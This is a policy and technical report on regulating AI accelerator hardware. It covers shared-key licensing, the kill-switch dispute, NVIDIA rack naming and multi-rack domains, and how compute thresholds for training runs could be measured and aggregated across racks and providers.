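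A single government could use licences to enforce its own rules. The United States, for example, could refuse to renew the licence of a rack that was found in China. But every other country with these racks would depend on the United States to keep them running. Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative for this reason.

Several governments could share control instead. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed their hardware in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024) because they expect AI to need international governance. If every government had to sign every renewal, any one could stop all the racks by refusing. If racks kept running until all the governments agreed to stop them, any one could protect a country that broke the rules. A majority or two-thirds requirement would avoid both kinds of veto.

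Requiring signatures from only some of the key holders would also make renewals more reliable. Suppose there are five key holders and each is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others. A renewal that needs all five signatures would fail about 5% of the time, while one that needs any three would fail about once in 100,000 attempts. According to Ansari, nobody has built a prototype of such a system for AI hardware. Its designers would still have to decide how long to wait for a key holder that doesn't respond.

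Someone who stole a signing key could issue unlimited licences but couldn't use the key to stop anyone else's accelerators. If the authority lost every copy of the key, all the accelerators that depended on it would eventually stop for good. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief with one key could unlock only one batch. A rack that had been repaired several times might then contain chips from different batches and need licences signed with several keys.

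### The dispute over kill switches

In 2025, US officials were considering tracking requirements for AI chips. That same year, Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA executives over possible "tracking and positioning" functions in the H20, an accelerator NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*.

NVIDIA responded in English and Chinese with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which denies that its GPUs contain any of these things and argues that they never should. The author was David Reber Jr., NVIDIA's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

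NVIDIA's main argument against kill switches is that hackers could exploit any control built for a government. It cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with a way for the government to read the data. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip. NVIDIA also compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It accepts monitoring software if the customer knows about it and consents.

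Advocates of licensing have answers to some of these concerns. Petrie and Aarne want the design to be open source, so that outsiders can check it for backdoors. Petrie's security blocks store no secret that an attacker could extract and have no "off" command that a hacker could send. Unlike the Clipper Chip, a licence doesn't need to give anyone access to the customer's data. O'Gara and colleagues add that reliable hardware controls might let governments avoid extending export restrictions to more countries, which would give vendors more customers.

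These answers address secret backdoors better than they address the parking brake. The customer would know about the licence but still couldn't run the hardware without someone else's approval. An attacker could also stop accelerators by blocking renewals for long enough, without sending an "off" command. O'Gara and colleagues themselves warn that too much central control could lead to overreach.

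NVIDIA has since decided to require cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. It describes the software as a way to verify the identity and location of accelerators, but doesn't mention switching them off. Huang (2026) told the Senate in *Statement of Jensen Huang* that no company could stop smuggling alone, and called for a partnership between industry and government.

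Renting out computing power would give a government some of the same control without new hardware. CNAS (2025) argues that US cloud companies could keep the chips and rent them to Chinese customers. Each contract renewal would be a chance to negotiate, whereas customers who buy chips replace them only every three to four years. The cloud company could also use its existing tools to end a customer's access. Renting wouldn't help if the cloud company broke the rules or if someone stole the rack.

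## What happens when one system spans several racks?

In most racks on sale today, the fast internal network does not extend beyond the rack. NVIDIA plans to extend it across eight racks, and Google, Amazon and Huawei already build systems whose fast network spans more than one rack. A seal around a single rack would enclose only part of such a system. Ordinary clusters are an even bigger problem for limits on AI training, because racks can share a training run without sharing a fast network of this kind.

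### Two meanings of "NVL576"

Until its GTC conference in March 2025, NVIDIA named racks like the NVL72 for the number of packages they held. It then switched to counting dies. *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) explained that the coming Vera Rubin rack would therefore be called NVL144, although it had 72 packages, like the NVL72.

Under that system, NVL576 was a single rack with 144 Rubin Ultra packages of four dies each. It was to be the first rack in the Kyber design, the planned successor to Oberon, NVIDIA's present 72-accelerator rack. Data Center Dynamics reported that the NVL576 rack would use about 600 kilowatts and launch in the second half of 2027.

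NVIDIA had gone back to counting packages by early 2026, and that March it redefined NVL576 as eight Oberon racks with 72 Rubin Ultra packages each. Copper connects the accelerators inside each rack, optical links connect the racks, and two layers of switches make the whole group one NVLink network. NVIDIA has a working internal prototype, Polyphe, built from GB200 hardware.

NVL144 now means one Kyber rack with 144 packages. NVL1152 is a larger system planned for Feynman, the generation after Rubin. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) describe it in *Nvidia* as eight Kyber racks.

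| Label | What it referred to | Packages | Compute dies | Racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | GB200 or Vera Rubin in an Oberon rack | 72 | 144 | 1 |
| NVL144 in 2025 | Vera Rubin in an Oberon rack | 72 | 144 | 1 |
| NVL144 in 2026 | Rubin Ultra in a Kyber rack | 144 | 288 | 1 |
| NVL576 in 2025 | Rubin Ultra in a Kyber rack | 144 | 576 | 1 |
| NVL576 in 2026 | Rubin Ultra in Oberon racks | 576 | 1,152 | 8 |
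| NVL1152 in 2025 | A rumoured denser Kyber rack | 288 | 1,152 | 1 |
| NVL1152 in 2026 | Feynman in Kyber racks | 1,152 | Not known | 8 |

The 2026 die counts assume that each Rubin Ultra package has two dies, which is reportedly the only version NVIDIA still plans to make.

Suppose a government had decided in 2025 to exempt systems up to the size of the coming Vera Rubin rack. It could have written the limit as "NVL144", as 144 dies or as one rack, and all three would have meant the same machine. They would treat NVIDIA's present designs very differently:

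| System, as now defined | Limit of "NVL144" | Limit of 144 dies | Limit of one rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72 | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| NVL144 | Exempt | Over the limit | Exempt |
| NVL576 | Over the limit | Over the limit | Exempt if each rack counts separately |
| NVL1152 | Over the limit | Over the limit | Exempt if each rack counts separately |

The label is the worst choice, because NVIDIA can change its meaning without changing any hardware. Under the 2025 definition, a licence for "one NVL576" would have covered about 5 exaflops at 8-bit precision (1 exaflop is 1,000 petaflops). Under the present definition it would cover about 10 exaflops, because the system has four times as many packages, each roughly half as powerful.

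A limit on dies would be unaffected by a change of name, but it would treat manufacturers unequally. AMD's older MI300X accelerator has eight compute dies in each package, so a limit of 144 dies would allow 72 Rubin accelerators but only 18 MI300Xs. A limit on racks would let an operator double its number of accelerators by switching from Oberon to Kyber racks.

### Will the larger systems arrive on time?

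In July 2026 SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published both of these reports by Patel and colleagues, posted an account on X of trouble with several of the planned systems. 龙, in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, gives the details:

- The Kyber NVL144 had slipped by more than 12 months, to 2028. Manufacturers were struggling with its midplane, a large circuit board that replaces the copper cables between compute and switch trays.
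- NVIDIA had cancelled a stopgap called NVL72x2, which joined two Oberon racks back to back with copper. Cloud companies disliked its odd design and the work of maintaining it.
- The NVL576 would probably be late or limited to small volumes, because of difficulties with the optical parts in its switches.
- NVIDIA had cancelled the four-die version of Rubin Ultra.

The manufacturer reportedly makes the 78-layer midplane by pressing together three 26-layer boards. Connecting 144 accelerators without it would take more than 20,000 cables. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* relays SemiAnalysis's view that NVIDIA would make up the shortfall by selling more Oberon racks.

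*Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) reports that NVIDIA denied the delay. The company said "our roadmap is intact", but Huang did not address the reported Kyber delay when he promised large volumes of Vera Rubin machines, according to *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin* (Shilov, 2026). Nobody mentioned Kyber on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) in August, where Huang predicted that the vast majority of the world's data centres would use the Vera Rubin NVL72.

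The denial doesn't settle the date, because a roadmap can be "intact" if every product is still on it but some arrive later. Whichever account is right, it seems doubtful that the NVL576 will be mass-produced. Patel and colleagues had already written in March that they expected NVIDIA to make it only in low volumes for testing, and that an earlier concept for joining eight GB200 racks had cost too much because of its optical parts.

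If SemiAnalysis is right, most of the NVIDIA racks that customers install before 2028 will still have 72 accelerators on a network that doesn't extend beyond the rack. That would give a regulator time to start with single racks, at least for NVIDIA's main products.

### Domains that already exceed a rack

Google's AI systems have spanned several racks for years. The company's Ironwood TPU machine has 9,216 accelerators in 144 blocks of 64, and each block fills about one rack. Each accelerator links directly only to its neighbours in a grid, so data for a distant one passes through others on the way. Optical switches join the blocks at their edges.

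*Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) names Amazon's Trainium 3 as another rival to NVIDIA's racks. Its largest version joins 144 accelerators across two racks. Amazon lists 362 petaflops at 8-bit precision for the whole system, almost the same as a single GB200 NVL72 rack. A limit on the number of racks would therefore count Amazon's system as two and NVIDIA's as one, despite their nearly equal computing power.

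Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, a third example, has 12 compute racks and four switch racks. A register of AI racks could easily leave out the switch racks because they contain no accelerators, but the system can't work as one machine without them.

AMD's plans are less clear. Helios keeps its scale-up domain inside one rack, but the UALink standard it uses allows up to 1,024 accelerators in a domain, enough for 14 Helios racks. SemiAnalysis wrote that AMD's next generation, the MI500X, could have a larger domain than Rubin Ultra. A leak in September 2025 described a system with 256 MI500 accelerators in two compute racks and the switches in a third, though the final design may differ.

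NVIDIA also has a product, the LPX rack, whose direct chip-to-chip links continue from one rack to the next. Each rack holds 256 LPUs, chips that the start-up Groq designed to answer users' requests quickly, and NVIDIA announced in August that the rack was in full production. Patel and colleagues report that each LPU has 90 lanes (high-speed data channels) to other LPUs in its rack and four more that can connect LPUs across four racks. By their figures, four racks would have 1,024 LPUs, with about as much computing power at 8 bits as 620 H100s.

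It is unclear whether four LPX racks should count as one scale-up domain. NVIDIA advertises several racks as a single inference engine, but only about 4% of each LPU's lanes leave its rack. A legal definition would need a minimum bandwidth, which would soon be out of date. Helios's scale-out network already gives each accelerator about 0.6 terabytes per second, compared with 0.9 from an H100's scale-up connections over NVLink.

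### What this means for seals

Sealing a rack made sense partly because the seal would enclose the whole fast network. But in an NVL576, some of the fastest traffic leaves every rack. According to Patel and colleagues, each Rubin Ultra in a Kyber rack has 72 lanes. If the Oberon version has the same number, and NVIDIA makes the network as fast between racks as inside them, up to 5,184 lanes' worth of traffic could leave each rack.

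Engineers can bundle many lanes into one connector, so an inspector wouldn't have to check thousands of plugs. But the operator would need to encrypt the data, because an optical fibre is easy to tap. A spy could use the same kind of optical splitters as Cankaya's verification design. Vera Rubin racks already encrypt NVLink traffic inside the cabinet. NVIDIA's description of the NVL576 doesn't cover whether the encryption would extend to the links between racks.

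Cables outside a rack are also much easier to rearrange. In an NVL72, someone would have to rebuild the backplane to connect a port somewhere else. With optical links between racks, a technician could presumably unplug a rack from one group and add it to another. Eight racks that an inspector recorded as one NVL576 could be split into two groups of four, or into eight separate NVL72s, and then be reconnected as one system before the next visit.

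Numbered seals on the plugs would show whether someone had moved the cables, but they wouldn't work for Google's machines. Google's optical switches use tiny mirrors to direct light from one fibre to another, so Google can regroup its blocks without touching a cable. Unbroken seals therefore wouldn't show an inspector which accelerators had worked together the day before.

### Proving which racks belong together

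A verifier could extend the proof for one rack to a multi-rack system by adding another layer. In an eight-rack system, one device in each rack would collect the evidence from that rack's trays, and a lead rack would collect the eight results. A rack like the GB200 NVL72 produces 126 signed reports, one from each of its 72 accelerators and six from each of its nine switch trays. Eight of these racks would produce 1,008 reports, not counting the second layer of switches, and software could easily process that many.

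Showing that nothing else was connected would be harder. In an NVL72, every switch port has an accelerator at the other end, so signed lists from the switches and accelerators could rule out a hidden accelerator. In an NVL576, the first layer of switches also needs ports that lead to a second layer. A hidden ninth rack could connect to that second layer without changing the lists from the original eight racks.

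The second-layer switches would therefore have to sign their own lists. If port 5 of a switch in rack A listed port 12 of a second-layer switch as its neighbour, that switch would have to list the same connection from its side. The operator would have to explain any port without a matching entry, though there could be an innocent reason, such as a broken link or a rack out for repair.

Optical links also remove a clue about location. Accelerators that share a copper network are probably in the same rack or in neighbouring ones, but fibre can run to another room or building. The verifier would need timing circuits in the links to show that eight racks were close together.

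### Three ways to draw the boundary

A regulator could treat the whole domain as the unit. Eight racks would share one manifest and one licence, and the operator could put them in a locked cage with cameras. The cage would enclose all the optical cables between the racks, so nobody would need to seal each plug. This would suit a rule limiting how many accelerators may work closely together, because the unit would cover the same accelerators as the network.

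The main weakness of treating a whole domain as the unit is that larger units change more often. At the 3% annual failure rate used earlier, an NVL576 would need a new accelerator about every three weeks. A full Ironwood machine would need one about every 32 hours, and its "cage" would be a large hall. An inspector would also learn very little from a count of domains, because one domain could be an eight-accelerator server or Google's 9,216-accelerator machine. An operator facing a limit on domain size could also disconnect a few cables before an inspection and reconnect them afterwards.

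The regulator could instead keep the rack as the unit, with a manifest for each one, and list the fast links between racks in a separate record. Software could then work out which racks belong to the same system. If rack A connects to rack B, and B connects to C, all three would count as one system even though no cable runs directly from A to C.

This keeps repairs simple, because replacing a tray would change one rack's manifest but not the list of connections. However, the register would have to include racks that hold only switches, and the version of the Chip Security Act offered to the House excludes switch chips. The approach also relies on signed port lists, which no vendor is known to supply.

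For machines like Google's, a list of current connections might be wrong within minutes. The regulator could instead record the largest system that the installed cables and switches could form, and apply its limits to that. This would overstate what an operator was doing on most days, but nobody could evade it by changing a software setting before an inspection.

The third possibility is to make the chip the unit again. Every accelerator would have its own entry, key and licence, which would stay the same if it moved between racks or domains. To limit the size of a group, the chips could check which others they were connected to, as in the "Fixed Set" proposal of O'Gara and colleagues. An authority could give each accelerator a signed certificate of membership, and accelerators would open a fast link only to others with a certificate for the same group. When an accelerator failed, the authority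 would issue a certificate for its replacement and cancel the old one, while the other 575 accelerators in an NVL576 could keep theirs.

Chip-level control is the only one of these approaches that would prevent a forbidden connection instead of recording it. It would also take the longest to introduce, since NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Amazon would each have to build the check into their accelerators. Google and Amazon run most of the accelerators they design, so a government might not want to rely on their word that the check was working.

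Registering the connections looks like the best option for an NVL576. It would describe the network more accurately than a list of chips would, and the regulator wouldn't have to re-certify eight racks after every repair.

### Training across an ordinary cluster

Even a perfect record of scale-up domains wouldn't show how large a training run was. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 H100s, in servers whose NVLink networks each joined only eight of them, so the run covered about 2,000 domains.

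NVIDIA's Vera Rubin POD uses current racks to hold as many accelerators as an NVL1152. Its 1,152 Rubin accelerators are in 16 NVL72 racks, each with its own NVLink network. The other 24 racks hold LPUs, host processors, storage and network switches, and an Ethernet or InfiniBand network connects all 40. A rule that limited each NVLink domain to 72 accelerators wouldn't affect the POD.

One common way to train a model on several racks works like this:

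1. Each rack holds a complete copy of the model and receives a different share of the training data.
2. The accelerators in the rack work through that data together, exchanging intermediate results over the scale-up network.
3. Each rack ends up with a list of suggested adjustments, one for every number in the model.
4. The racks average their lists over the scale-out network, make the same adjustments to every copy, and begin the next step.

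Most of the communication happens in the second stage, inside the rack. The racks need to exchange data with each other only once per step, so the network between them can be much slower. Helios has up to 43 terabytes per second of scale-out bandwidth (between racks), compared with 260 inside the rack.

A rough calculation shows that 43 terabytes per second is plenty. Suppose 21 Helios racks are training a model with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers), and each suggested adjustment to a parameter takes two bytes. If the racks average their adjustments by a standard method, each rack sends and receives about 3.8 terabytes per step. The exchange takes about 0.2 seconds if half of the 43 terabytes per second is available in each direction.

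Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text. If the racks process 17 million tokens per step, each step needs about 10^20 operations, which would take about 8.5 seconds at 40% of the racks' peak speed. Averaging the adjustments over the network would add about 2% to that time. Even if the network reached only a tenth of its advertised speed, the averaging would take about two seconds, and the racks could do some of it while still calculating.

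The racks don't have to be in one building. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tested a method called DiLoCo, in which groups of machines train separately for many steps before exchanging results. With eight groups and small models, it performed as well as ordinary training while sending 1/500 as much data. NVIDIA already sells networking equipment for connecting data centres on different campuses.

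### How many racks does a large training run need?

The 2023 US executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same number. A Helios rack has a peak speed of about 1.4 exaflops at 8 bits. If a training run uses 40% of that, the time it needs is:

time in seconds = 10^26 ÷ (number of racks × 1.4 × 10^18 × 0.4)

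| Helios racks | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 years |
| 8 | 258 days |
| 21 | 98 days |
| 100 | 21 days |

One rack would take so long that its owner would probably replace it before the run finished. With 21 racks, the same run takes about 100 days. The European Union's threshold for its strictest rules on general-purpose models is 10^25 operations, and a single Helios rack could reach that in about seven months.

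The largest sites far exceed this scale. NVIDIA expects a planned campus in Ohio to hold about 1.5 million of its accelerators per hardware generation. If that figure counts Rubin packages, they would fill about 20,800 NVL72 racks and could perform 10^26 operations in less than three hours, assuming one job could use them all at 40% of their peak.

### Why usage has to be added up

A limit on each rack doesn't limit a training run that spans several racks. Suppose an operating licence allowed each rack 10^25 operations a year. Ten Helios racks could together reach 10^26 in about seven months without any rack exceeding its allowance, even if every meter were accurate and every licence valid.

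The regulator could lower the allowance, but to guarantee that 10,000 racks together could not reach 10^26 operations, it would have to set each rack's allowance at 10^22. A Helios rack running at 40% of its peak would use that up in about five hours. The limit would stop almost all ordinary work, including answering users' questions.

Adding up the readings from all of an operator's racks would avoid this, but the total would still include much more than training. An operator with 500 busy Helios racks would pass 10^26 operations about every four days, even if it never trained a model. Because the total is an upper limit on the size of a training run, it can rule out a large run at a small company whose racks have performed too few operations, but it can't show what a large company's racks have been doing.

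For large operators, the regulator would need a total for each training run. The operator could declare which accelerators worked on which job, and the accelerators' meters could sign the amounts. Network records could help check these declarations, since racks training together exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals.

Heavy traffic between racks doesn't prove that they are training a model. In the LPX set-up that Patel and colleagues describe, GPU racks and LPU racks answer a single request together, exchanging data for every token they produce. To tell training from answering requests, the regulator might have to inspect a sample of the work itself, as in Cankaya's proposal to repeat randomly chosen parts of it.

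A developer could also divide a run among several cloud companies. If three each supplied seven of the 21 racks, each would see only about 3.3 × 10^25 operations, a third of the reporting threshold. Somebody would have to combine the companies' records by customer and check whether customers with different names were working for the same developer.

Splitting the run over time would hide it in a similar way. Developers routinely save copies of a partly trained model so that they can resume after a fault. They could train on one group of racks for a month, move the saved copy to a second group, and finish on a third. To add up the operations, the regulator would need a record that followed the model between groups. Each saved copy could carry a signed total of the operations used so far, and each rack's meter would add its share before the model moved to the next group.
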